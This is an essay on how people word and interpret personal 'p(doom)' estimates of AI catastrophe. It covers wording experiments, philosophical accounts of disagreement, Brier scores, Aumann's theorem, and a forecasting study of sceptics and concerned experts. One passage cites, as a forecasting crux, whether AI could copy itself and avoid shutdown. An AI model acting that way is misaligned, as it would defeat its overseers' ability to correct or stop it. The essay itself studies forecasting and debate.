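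The study of listeners involved 128 students. In one example, Colin says "I am 70% sure I'll win the poker tournament", while Shane says "I think there is a 70% chance I'll win the poker tournament". Participants had to decide which man was thinking about his own skill and which about the skill of all the players. They tended to match "sure" with the first and "chance" with the second. Across ten such pairs, "sure" suggested that the speaker was thinking about the particular case, had a feeling of knowing, or could control the outcome. "Chance" suggested that the speaker was thinking about how often such things happen, or about forces outside their control.

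The 105 students in the main analysis gave the predicted answer on an average of 7.8 of the ten items, compared with the five expected from guessing. But seeing the two sentences side by side must have drawn their attention to the difference, and a listener who hears only one sentence may infer much less.

A later study in the series avoided this problem. In it, 299 students estimated how likely it was that a friend called Tom had worn a cap the day before. They had some impression of having seen him in it and knew how often he wore one. Those who completed "I am __% sure" relied more on the impression, and those who completed "I'd say there is a __% chance" relied more on his habits. The wording can therefore influence how people reach a figure as well as how others understand it.

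People in the AI debate who give a p(doom) mostly use likelihood words such as "chance". One reason may be, as Ülkümen and colleagues suggest, that these words sound more natural with low probabilities. "I am 20 percent sure that AI will kill everyone" sounds like a clumsy way of saying that it probably won't. In their study, 154 students filled in their own probabilities for various events, and found the "chance" wording more natural for 68 percent of the events to which they gave 50 percent or less.

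Likelihood words are also more common in statements based on calculation. In two years of *New York Times* articles, Ülkümen and colleagues found that writers and the people they quoted used likelihood words in 94 percent of statements based on calculation or logic, but in 51 percent of those based on intuition or on no stated source. A reader used to this could easily assume that a p(doom) comes from a calculation, though few speakers have done one like Robins's. That assumption would help explain Jake Gold's complaint that people take "10%" for an expert estimate.

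### Does the pronoun or the type of word do the work?

Løhre and Teigen argued in 2016 that the pronoun was perhaps more important than the type of word, because "certain" suggests one kind of uncertainty after "I am" and another after "it is". Fox and Ülkümen replied that the two do different jobs. They asked 192 people to rate eight sentences about whether it would rain the next day, on a scale from 1 (the speaker's own opinion) to 4 (objective facts, computation or consensus). The average ratings were:

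| First-person wording | Rating | Impersonal wording | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| "I am 80% certain" | 2.22 | "It is 80% certain" | 3.04 |
| "I am 80% sure" | 2.08 | "It is 80% sure" | 2.89 |
| "I think there is an 80% probability" | 2.01 | "There is an 80% probability" | 3.12 |
| "I'd say there is an 80% chance" | 1.81 | "There is an 80% chance" | 3.01 |

The impersonal wording raised the rating by about one point, and by somewhat more when the sentence contained "probability" or "chance". If Evan Hubinger's readers reacted the same way, the headlines that replaced "I personally think" with "says there's" made his figure sound much more like a finding.

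The same people also rated whether the speaker was thinking about the current signs of rain or about what usually follows such signs. The pronoun made no difference to these ratings, while "probability" and "chance" moved them towards what usually happens. Fox and Ülkümen conclude that listeners use the pronoun to judge how subjective a statement is, and the type of word to judge what kind of uncertainty the speaker has in mind. The effect of word type was only 0.13 of a point on a four-point scale, so it is much weaker support for their view than the effect of the pronoun. They suggest that the effect may be small partly because their question about signs was unfamiliar.

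Teigen and Løhre (2017) replied in *Expressing (un)certainty in no uncertain terms*. According to Juanchich and colleagues' summary, Teigen and Løhre agreed that "I" makes a statement sound subjective, but explained that this is because the subject of the sentence shows who or what is uncertain. "I am uncertain", unlike "it is uncertain", places the uncertainty in a person. They also objected that "I think there is an 80% probability" is not a fair match for "it is 80% certain", because it has two subjects and two expressions of uncertainty.

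That objection is a good one. "My probability is 80 percent" would have avoided it and tested the effect of the pronoun more cleanly than the experiment's longer sentences, because it differs from "the probability is 80 percent" only in the word "my".

"My p(doom)" combines a first-person word with a likelihood word, so the two accounts make different predictions about it. On Fox and Ülkümen's account, "my" makes the figure sound like an opinion, while "p" makes the listener think about chance or how often such things happen. On Teigen and Løhre's account, "my" should make the listener attribute the uncertainty to gaps in the speaker's knowledge. Juanchich and colleagues proposed a compromise in which both words show where the uncertainty comes from and their effects combine. If so, "my p(doom) is 20 percent" should seem more personal than "the probability of doom is 20 percent" but less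 so than "I am 20 percent certain of doom".

On all three accounts, "my p(doom)" should sound more subjective than "the probability of doom". The accounts differ on whether the listener will expect more research to change the number. Løhre and Teigen (2020) report a relevant experiment with 221 people in *How to admit uncertainty and still be trusted*. Participants thought further information was more likely to make a leader surer if he had said "I am uncertain", and more likely to make no difference if he had said "it is uncertain". If "my" works like "I am", a legislator who hears "my p(doom) is 20 percent" should think that funding research would help settle the figure. If the likelihood word matters more than "my", he may think the outcome is partly a matter of luck.

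### Scientists, leaders and AI systems

The largest recent set of experiments, nine studies with 2,784 people, tested claims of certainty (Teigen and Juanchich 2024, *Do claims about certainty make estimates less certain?*). In one scenario, a noise wakes a couple at night and one asks the other the time. When the answer was "It is three o'clock", 70 percent of participants thought the speaker had checked. This fell to 38 percent for "It is certainly three o'clock" and 28 percent for "I am certain it is three o'clock". People seem to take claims of certainty, especially the speaker's own certainty, as a sign that the speaker is guessing.

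In the last study, 481 people read forecasts by a climate scientist. When the scientist said "I am certain" that Australia would warm by at least 1.5 degrees by 2050, participants gave this a probability of 65 percent on average. They gave it 74 percent when the scientist said "It is certain" and 69 percent when the scientist didn't mention certainty. Responses to a forecast about rainfall in Africa showed a similar but statistically unreliable pattern.

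This counts against the advice that experts should say "I". The climate scientist was an expert too, and the sample was about six times as large as the one with Miro. But participants in the two experiments answered different questions. A listener could find an expert more knowledgeable for speaking in the first person and still trust the forecast less.

Løhre and Teigen's 2023 studies are closer to the situation of an AI executive, who has to make decisions while admitting doubt. In the first, 259 people read about leaders who chose between two options after saying either "I am quite uncertain" or "it is quite uncertain" which was better. On average, participants rated the leaders' competence 3.8 out of 7 with "I am" and 4.7 with "it is". When the leaders said they were certain, the pronoun made no significant difference. Nor did it significantly affect competence ratings in the experiment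 with 221 people, where some leaders delayed the decision so they could gather more information. Across the whole series, though, "it is uncertain" had a moderate advantage. Participants also rated leaders who said "I am uncertain" as more honest about uncertainty, so an executive who gives a personal p(doom) may seem less competent but partly make up for it by seeming more candid.

In a 2024 experiment on hedging by AI systems, Sunnie Kim and colleagues had 404 people answer medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When its answers began with words like "I'm not sure, but", people agreed with them less often and got more questions right. An impersonal hedge, such as "It's not clear, but", had weaker effects that were not statistically significant. This suggests that listeners notice first-person doubt even when the speaker is a machine, though the impersonal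 hedge's true effect may not be smaller. None of the hedges included a probability.

### From football and task deadlines to AI catastrophe

None of these experiments used a statement about AI catastrophe. The result most likely to carry over is that a statement like "my p(doom) is 20 percent" sounds more like an opinion than one like "the probability of doom is 20 percent". Fox and Ülkümen found this difference to be large for all four pairs of sentences, and there is no obvious reason why it should be limited to statements about the weather.

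The 10-point gap doesn't carry over to p(doom), because it comes from figures around the middle of the scale and many people's p(doom) is much lower. Subtracting 10 points from a first-person figure of 20 percent would halve it, and listeners couldn't subtract 10 points from Yann LeCun's figure, which is below 10 percent. The thresholds of 60 and 69 percent don't carry over either, because hardly anyone would wait for a 60 percent chance of extinction before advising precautions. A legislator might still act on a lower figure if an expert says "the probability is" than if she says "my p(doom) is", but nobody can work out how much lower from studies of advice about medicines and exams.

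Listeners are also familiar with football and task deadlines. They know roughly how often favourites lose and tasks overrun, and they soon find out whether a prediction was right. They have no such experience of AI catastrophe to compare with the speaker's figure, so they may rely more on the wording, or they may ignore it and judge the figure by the speaker's job. Leo and Miro also had nothing to sell. People who suspect an AI company of hyping its products could hear "I personally think" as frankness or as a legal disclaimer.

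Researchers could test this by randomly assigning people to read either Hubinger's sentence as he wrote it or a version with "there is" in place of "I personally think". They could then ask readers whether they take the figure as an opinion or a research result, what evidence they think Hubinger has for it, and how likely they think extinction is. If half the readers of each version were also told that he leads a team at Anthropic, the researchers could compare the effect of the wording with the effect of knowing his job.

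## Does the disagreement disappear when both sides report credences?

Suppose Alice says "my p(doom) is 20 percent" and Bob says "mine is 2 percent". Both can be telling the truth, just as two people can truthfully report different heights for themselves. But people don't argue after comparing heights, and Alice and Bob probably will argue about their numbers. If neither has said anything that the other denies, it isn't obvious what they are arguing about.

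### When "doom" means two things

Sometimes Alice and Bob disagree only about what "p(doom)" means. Isaac King's *Stop talking about p(doom)* (2024) lists several meanings of the term: the probability that AI kills everyone within 5 to 10 years, or within 80 to 200 years, or the probability that everyone dies soon after AI reaches human-level general ability, or soon after it reaches superintelligence, supposing that it ever does. Someone who thinks such AI is far off but deadly would give a very low probability of doom in the next ten years and a very high one of doom soon after it arrives. Alice and Bob could therefore agree on all these probabilities and still report 20 and 2 percent, because each is reporting a different one.

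A commenter on King's post describes a worse confusion. One person gives a p(doom) of 90 percent because she expects humanity to lose control of its future, though not to die out. Another gives 5 percent because he is thinking only of AI killing everyone. He privately puts the loss of control at 95 percent and accepts it in exchange for having AI. Their figures are 85 points apart, although they expect nearly the same future and disagree mainly about whether it is acceptable.

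Matching figures can mislead too. *Taboo P(doom)* points out that two people might share a p(doom) while one imagines AI taking humans apart for their atoms and the other imagines a slow loss of power in which nobody dies and people may live very good lives.

Even with the outcome and the date fixed, a figure depends on what the speaker assumes will happen first. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a Forecasting Research Institute survey in which experts estimated how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe by 2100 that kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. The median answer was 2 percent if AI progresses slowly up to 2030 and 10 percent if it progresses rapidly. Two experts who agreed with both forecasts could still quote different figures if they assumed different rates of progress.

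People can clear up all of this by saying what they mean. Suppose Alice and Bob have done that, and both are talking about AI causing extinction or a permanent loss of human control before 2100, on the world's actual course. Alice still says 20 percent and Bob still says 2 percent.

### Moore, Stevenson and MacFarlane

The philosopher G. E. Moore raised the same puzzle about morality in *Ethics* (1912), where he argued against the theory that moral statements report the speaker's feelings. If "gambling is wrong" meant only "I disapprove of gambling", then someone who said it and someone who denied it could both be right, each about their own feelings. Two people could then never disagree about whether gambling is wrong. Moore rejected the theory because he thought it obvious that people do disagree about such things.

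Moore's argument is a serious problem for anyone who thinks "the probability of doom is 20 percent" is a disguised credence report. "My p(doom) is 20 percent" is openly a credence report, so here we have to accept his premise that Alice's sentence and Bob's don't contradict each other. But Alice and Bob could still disagree, unless people can disagree only by contradicting each other.

The American philosopher Charles Stevenson denied that disagreement disappears when each side reports only its own attitude. He distinguished disagreement in belief from disagreement in attitude. Suppose two friends want to dine together, but one wants a restaurant with music and the other can't stand music at dinner. Both report their preferences truthfully, and they may agree on every fact about the restaurants, but they can't both have what they want. Stevenson thought that much moral disagreement is disagreement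 in attitude. G. E. Moore later admitted that he had overlooked this possibility.

Stevenson's reply doesn't apply directly to credences, because a credence isn't a wish. Alice would be delighted if doom were less likely than she thinks. If her credence conflicts with Bob's, the conflict must be of a different kind from the one between a taste for music and a taste for quiet.

John MacFarlane's book *Assessment Sensitivity* (2014) distinguishes two ways attitudes can conflict. They conflict in the first way when a person couldn't adopt the other's attitude without giving up some of her own, and in the second when the two attitudes can't both be accurate. If Alice believes the train leaves at nine and Bob believes it leaves at ten, their beliefs conflict in both ways. Differing preferences about music conflict only in the first way, because preferences can't be accurate or inaccurate.

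The credences clearly conflict in the first way, because Alice can't become 2 percent confident of doom and stay 20 percent confident of it. But that alone doesn't show that she and Bob disagree. A woman in Norway who thinks "I am in Oslo" doesn't disagree with a man in France who thinks "I am in Paris", even though nobody could sensibly think both at once, because their thoughts are about different people. Alice's and Bob's credences, however, are about the same event, which would affect them both.

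Whether both credences can be accurate depends on what accuracy means for a credence. If it means matching the support that one shared body of evidence gives, then 20 and 2 percent can't both be accurate, provided the evidence supports a single figure. If it means being close to what actually happens, neither credence will be perfectly accurate, since doom will either happen or not, but one will be closer than the other.

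So Alice's and Bob's reports can both be true even though the credences they report are incompatible. Moore's argument counts against the idea that Alice and Bob contradict each other, but they still disagree about doom.

### What the difference amounts to in numbers

The Brier score measures how close a forecast was to the outcome. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower is better. If doom happens, Alice scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64 and Bob scores (1 − 0.02)² = 0.9604. If it doesn't, she scores 0.2² = 0.04 and he scores 0.02² = 0.0004.

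Neither of them knows which pair of scores is coming, but each can work out an average using their own credence as the weight. For Alice, her own expected score is 0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 0.04 = 0.16. Doing the same for everyone gives:

| | Alice's score | Bob's score |
|---|---|---|
| If doom happens | 0.64 | 0.9604 |
| If doom doesn't happen | 0.04 | 0.0004 |
| Average that Alice expects | 0.16 | 0.1924 |
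| Average that Bob expects | 0.052 | 0.0196 |

Alice and Bob each expect the other to do worse by 0.0324, the square of the gap between their credences (0.18²). Each therefore thinks the other's credence is the worse one to have. The friends choosing a restaurant, by contrast, needn't think there is anything wrong with each other's taste.

A critic can object that forecasters use the Brier score partly because it has this property. Under any such rule, a forecaster expects her own honest figure to score best, so the result was guaranteed before Alice and Bob reported their figures. The objection is fair, so the calculation can't prove that they disagree, but it does show what their disagreement consists of and that it concerns something outside both of them.

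The difference also affects what they want done. Let L be the loss from doom, and suppose that some measure, perhaps a long international pause in building more powerful AI, would remove the risk completely but cause a loss of 0.1L. Alice expects to lose 0.2L without the measure and 0.1L with it, so she wants it. Bob expects to lose 0.02L without it and 0.1L with it, so he thinks it would increase the expected loss by 0.08L. The world can't both pause and carry on, so they now have a disagreement in attitude of just the kind that Stevenson described, although they may care equally about human survival and differ only in their credences.

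Two people with credences of 2 and 20 percent would disagree about the measure only if it cost between 2 and 20 percent of the loss L. Both would support it if it cost 1 percent of L, and both would oppose it if it cost half of L. People with identical credences can also want opposite policies, for instance if one of them gives much more weight to future generations.

### Why a bet won't settle it

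When two people disagree about an ordinary event, economists often suggest that they bet. Suppose Alice gives a horse a 20 percent chance of winning a race and Bob gives it 2 percent. If Bob sold Alice a $10 ticket that pays $100 if the horse wins, both would expect to profit. After many such bets, the better judge of horses would be richer.

Alice has already turned down a ticket like that on doom, because she couldn't spend the winnings. The usual solution is for the optimist to pay first. Suppose, for simplicity, that their figures are for the next ten years. Bob gives Alice $100 today, and she pays him back a larger sum in ten years if people are still here. She breaks even on average if she repays 100 / 0.8 = $125, and he breaks even if he receives 100 / 0.98 = $102.04. Both should expect to gain from any repayment between those amounts.

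But this is a loan, and people have many reasons to borrow. Repaying $125 after ten years means paying about 2.3 percent interest a year. Alice's decision will depend far more on what her bank charges than on her view of AI. The economist Bryan Caplan made a real bet of this kind with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2017. Caplan paid $100 up front, and Yudkowsky agreed to pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, if unaligned AI hadn't ended the world by the start of 2030. Over thirteen years that comes to about 5.5 percent a year above inflation, which someone short of cash might accept even if he had never worried about AI.

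Settling the bet wouldn't show who was right either. Alice has to repay Bob if humanity survives, but she thought survival was 80 percent likely. Brier scores wouldn't settle the question either, because survival would give Bob a better score by about 0.04 on a single event, and nobody would be left to calculate the scores after an extinction. A forecaster who cared only about her ranking would therefore report a zero probability of doom.

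### Aumann's theorem

Alice and Bob might make more progress by taking each other's numbers seriously. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under certain conditions, two rational people can't knowingly hold different credences. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* says that the two people must be rational Bayesians with identical priors, meaning that they had the same credences before any evidence came in. Their rationality and their present credences must also be common knowledge. Something is common knowledge if both people know it, both know that the other knows it, and so on without end.

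The proof starts from all the possibilities that Alice and Bob's common knowledge leaves open. Since Alice's 20 percent is common knowledge, her credence is 20 percent in every one of them, whatever private evidence she has there. Averaging her credence over them, using the shared prior, gives a 20 percent probability of doom. Doing the same with Bob's credence gives 2 percent. The same prior and possibilities can't give two different averages, so the credences can't both be common knowledge unless they are equal.

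A card example shows how people might reach agreement by reporting only their credences. Somebody draws a card from an ordinary pack. Alice glimpses only its colour, Bob glimpses only whether it is a picture card, and each knows which feature the other saw. Alice says her credence that it is the king of hearts is 1 in 26, and Bob says his is 1 in 12. Bob can tell from her figure that the card is red, because otherwise she would have said zero, and Alice can tell from his that it is a jack, queen or king. There are six red picture cards, so both move to 1 in 6, which is higher than either of their original credences.

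The same thing can happen with doom. Suppose Alice and Bob both started at 10 percent, which is odds of 1 to 9, and each knows this. Alice's private evidence brought her to 20 percent, or 1 to 4, so it must have multiplied the odds by 9/4. Bob's brought him to 2 percent, or 1 to 49, so it must have multiplied them by 9/49. If the two bodies of evidence are independent of each other, both on the assumption that doom will come and on the assumption that it won't, each can now combine them:

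1/9 × 9/4 × 9/49 = 9/196

Odds of 9 to 196 are a probability of 9/205, or about 4.4 percent. Both should move to that figure, Alice much further than Bob. In more complicated cases, one announcement may not be enough. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that if there are finitely many possibilities, two such people will reach agreement by announcing their revised credences back and forth.

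For ideal reasoners like these, the difference disappears when both sides report their credences, because each report gives the listener a reason to change her mind about doom. If credence reports only told her about the speaker, as reports of height do, she would have no reason to change her own credence. Geoffrey Hinton treats other people's credences as evidence in this way when he gives his lower figure, which allows for their views.

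Real people don't meet the theorem's conditions. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* singles out identical priors as doubtful and adds that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. In the AI debate, some people give figures for effect, others give a figure that changes from day to day, and listeners often suspect a commercial motive. The theorem is still useful when two people have swapped honest figures and remain far apart, because it implies that they started from different priors, that at least one of them doesn't trust the other's reasoning, or that one of them isn't being rational.

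### Eight weeks of argument

*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes a project that tested what happens when people who disagree about doom really try to understand each other. The Forecasting Research Institute ran it in April and May 2023. In the Institute's earlier forecasting tournament, the median AI expert had given 3 percent for extinction caused by AI by 2100, and the median superforecaster 0.38 percent. Neither group had persuaded the other, and some readers thought the superforecasters just hadn't engaged with the arguments.

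So the researchers picked 22 people who disagreed strongly and gave them much more time. The eleven "sceptics" were nine superforecasters and two domain experts, and the eleven "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject. The sceptics spent a median of 80 hours on the project and the concerned participants 31. They argued on an online forum, and every two weeks each had a call with someone from the other side in which the two had to summarise each other's views.

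The researchers also removed most of the ambiguity in "doom". They asked for the probability that by 2100 AI would cause either human extinction or an "unrecoverable collapse", which they defined as at least a million years with either a world economy below $1 trillion a year or a population below one million.

| | Median at the start | Median at the end | Range at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sceptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
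| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

Even the small movement had little to do with persuasion. Six of the concerned participants lowered their figures and none raised them. Three of the six said that governments and the public were responding to AI better than they had expected. One had moved some probability from catastrophe as the study defined it to an AI "takeover", so at least part of that drop was a change of category. One gave no reason. Only one said they better understood an argument, which concerned how often other species had died out after humans arrived.

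Rosenberg and colleagues found moderate evidence that the disagreement wasn't due to misunderstanding, since each group could summarise the other's case well. Different expectations for the next few years didn't explain much of it either. Participants searched for "cruxes", questions that would be answered by 2030 and whose answers would change people's estimates. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself and avoid shutdown. The researchers calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5 on average.

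Both sides put the probability of AI outperforming people at almost all economically relevant cognitive work by 2100 at about 90 percent. But the concerned group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics put the probability of a wider set of disasters over the next thousand years, including a halving of the population and widespread misery, at 30 percent, and the concerned group put it at 40 percent.

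The two sides still disagree in substance about this century, because both answered the same question with the same deadline. When the researchers asked about a less extreme outcome, AI killing more than 60 percent of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the two sides' medians were 1 and 32 percent.

Aumann's conditions suggest a better explanation. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned started from the observation that a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones when it arrived, as humans did with large mammals on most continents. The concerned also trusted multi-step theoretical arguments, which the sceptics thought were of little use for prediction. Participants treated other people's credences as evidence, but they seem to have listened mainly to people they already trusted. For each group, one of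 the most informative cruxes was whether its own peers would change their minds.

The study involved 22 people whom the researchers had chosen because they disagreed, so it can't show how most people would behave. But similar stubbornness appears outside the AI debate. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports a survey of scholars who had worked on joint studies with their opponents. About 34 percent described some change of belief, 24 percent described none, and 41 percent said it was complicated.

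A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* argued that the concerned side should have moved further than the other. He thought that if a long argument fails to persuade clever people with excellent forecasting records, that is a strong sign that the argument isn't good enough.

Later results from the Institute's tournament weaken his point. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, 38 of the 172 questions have been resolved, and superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall. But AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given only a 2.3 percent chance and experts 8.6 percent. Forecasters' accuracy on the 38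 questions did not correlate significantly with their views on long-term risk. So the superforecasters' short-term record isn't a strong reason for Alice to lower her credence to 2 percent, and the experts' greater accuracy on AI is only a weak reason for Bob to raise his.

The two groups have since moved closer on a related question. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares answers from the summer of 2025 and the following spring about how much AI will have changed society by 2040. On a scale that runs up to 10, the experts' mean rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, which cut the gap by about half. But the scale measures the size of AI's impact, whether good or bad, so Alice and Bob could agree on it completely and still say 20 and 2 percent for doom.

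### When neither side has made a mistake

Some of the disagreement may still disappear if Alice and Bob report different credences and neither is at fault. Before the card players spoke, Alice's 1 in 26 was right for someone who had seen only the colour, and Bob's 1 in 12 was right for someone who had seen only that it was a picture card. It would be odd to call that a dispute, since each could agree that they would have given the other's answer in the other's place. If Alice has seen confidential test results at an AI company and Bob hasn't, their difference over doom may also be no one's fault. They still can't both get the policy they want, but the remedy is for Alice to share the results, if she is allowed to.

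Disagreement that comes from different priors is harder to resolve, because Alice and Bob may have no evidence left to share. Suppose they have read all the same papers. Alice started at 10 percent and Bob at about 0.9 percent, and the papers multiplied the odds of doom by 9/4 for each. Her odds rose from 1:9 to 1:4, which is 20 percent, and his rose from about 1:110 to 1:49, which is 2 percent. They responded to the evidence in the same way, so when Bob reports his 2 percent, Alice learns his prior but nothing new about AI.

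If subjectivists such as Ramsey and de Finetti are right that reason requires only coherence, neither side has made a mistake in reasoning. But each still expects the other's credence to score worse, and they will still vote differently on the pause.

Reporting credences does not by itself remove the disagreement. If, as subjectivists hold, the evidence supports no single figure, neither side would misjudge the evidence by saying "the probability of doom is" instead of "my p(doom) is." If the evidence does support a single figure, at least one side has a credence that doesn't fit it, even when both report their numbers in the first person.

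People can also argue about their starting points. The forecasters' starting points were claims about how fast the world changes and what happens when a more intelligent species appears, and history provides evidence about both. The participant who lowered their estimate after looking again at how often humans had driven other species extinct was correcting a starting point of this kind. Some philosophers would add that Alice should move towards Bob even if she can't find a mistake in his reasoning, since she has no reason to trust her own starting point over his. If both did that, the gap would shrink without either of them learning anything more about AI.

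### Yudkowsky's alternative to p(doom)

Yudkowsky wants people to stop exchanging these numbers, although he has given one above 95 percent himself. *Yudkowsky on "Don't use p(doom)"*, a LessWrong post, reproduces a thread in which he compares a person's p(doom) to an astrological sign. He complains that people give the figure without stating what they assume will be done about AI, and that two people with the same figure may have very different ideas of how things work. Most people have had no training in giving probabilities, and he suspects that forcing rough intuitions into numbers distorts them. He proposes asking people instead for the "minimum necessary and sufficient policy" that they think would prevent extinction.

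The proposal is useful because it focuses directly on what people want done. A commenter on the post recalls a fruitless argument about the value of free speech that ended in agreement as soon as he described the rules he wanted for social media. In the AI debate, one sceptic in the forecasters' study thought that a 1 percent chance of losing 60 percent of humanity called for the same policy response as a 25 percent chance, so that sceptic and a worried opponent might likewise find they had little to disagree about.

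Other commenters had trouble with the wording. One asked whose policy was meant, since a treaty, an American regulation and a change of heart at the leading AI companies differ greatly. Another doubted that any policy is both necessary and sufficient, because if several would each work, no single one is necessary. "Prevent" also implies that a policy either stops extinction or doesn't, and a third commenter asked whether a policy that left a 10 percent risk would count, or one that left a 1 percent risk. A defender replied that someone who asks how to fix a door wants to hear about the broken hinge and doesn't need the probability that a new hinge will work. But door repairs are more predictable than the future of AI.

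*In partial defence of p(doom)* argues for keeping the number, but for a more limited use. Asking people what they believe is a good way to get them to say why they believe it, and they can then discuss the reasons. That would suit Alice and Bob if they want to understand each other. If they have to vote, they need more than reasons and more than their answers to Yudkowsky's question. Both might answer that an international pause is the least that would prevent extinction. Bob would still vote against the pause if it would do a tenth as much harm as doom, and to explain his vote he would have to say how likely he thinks doom is without a pause.
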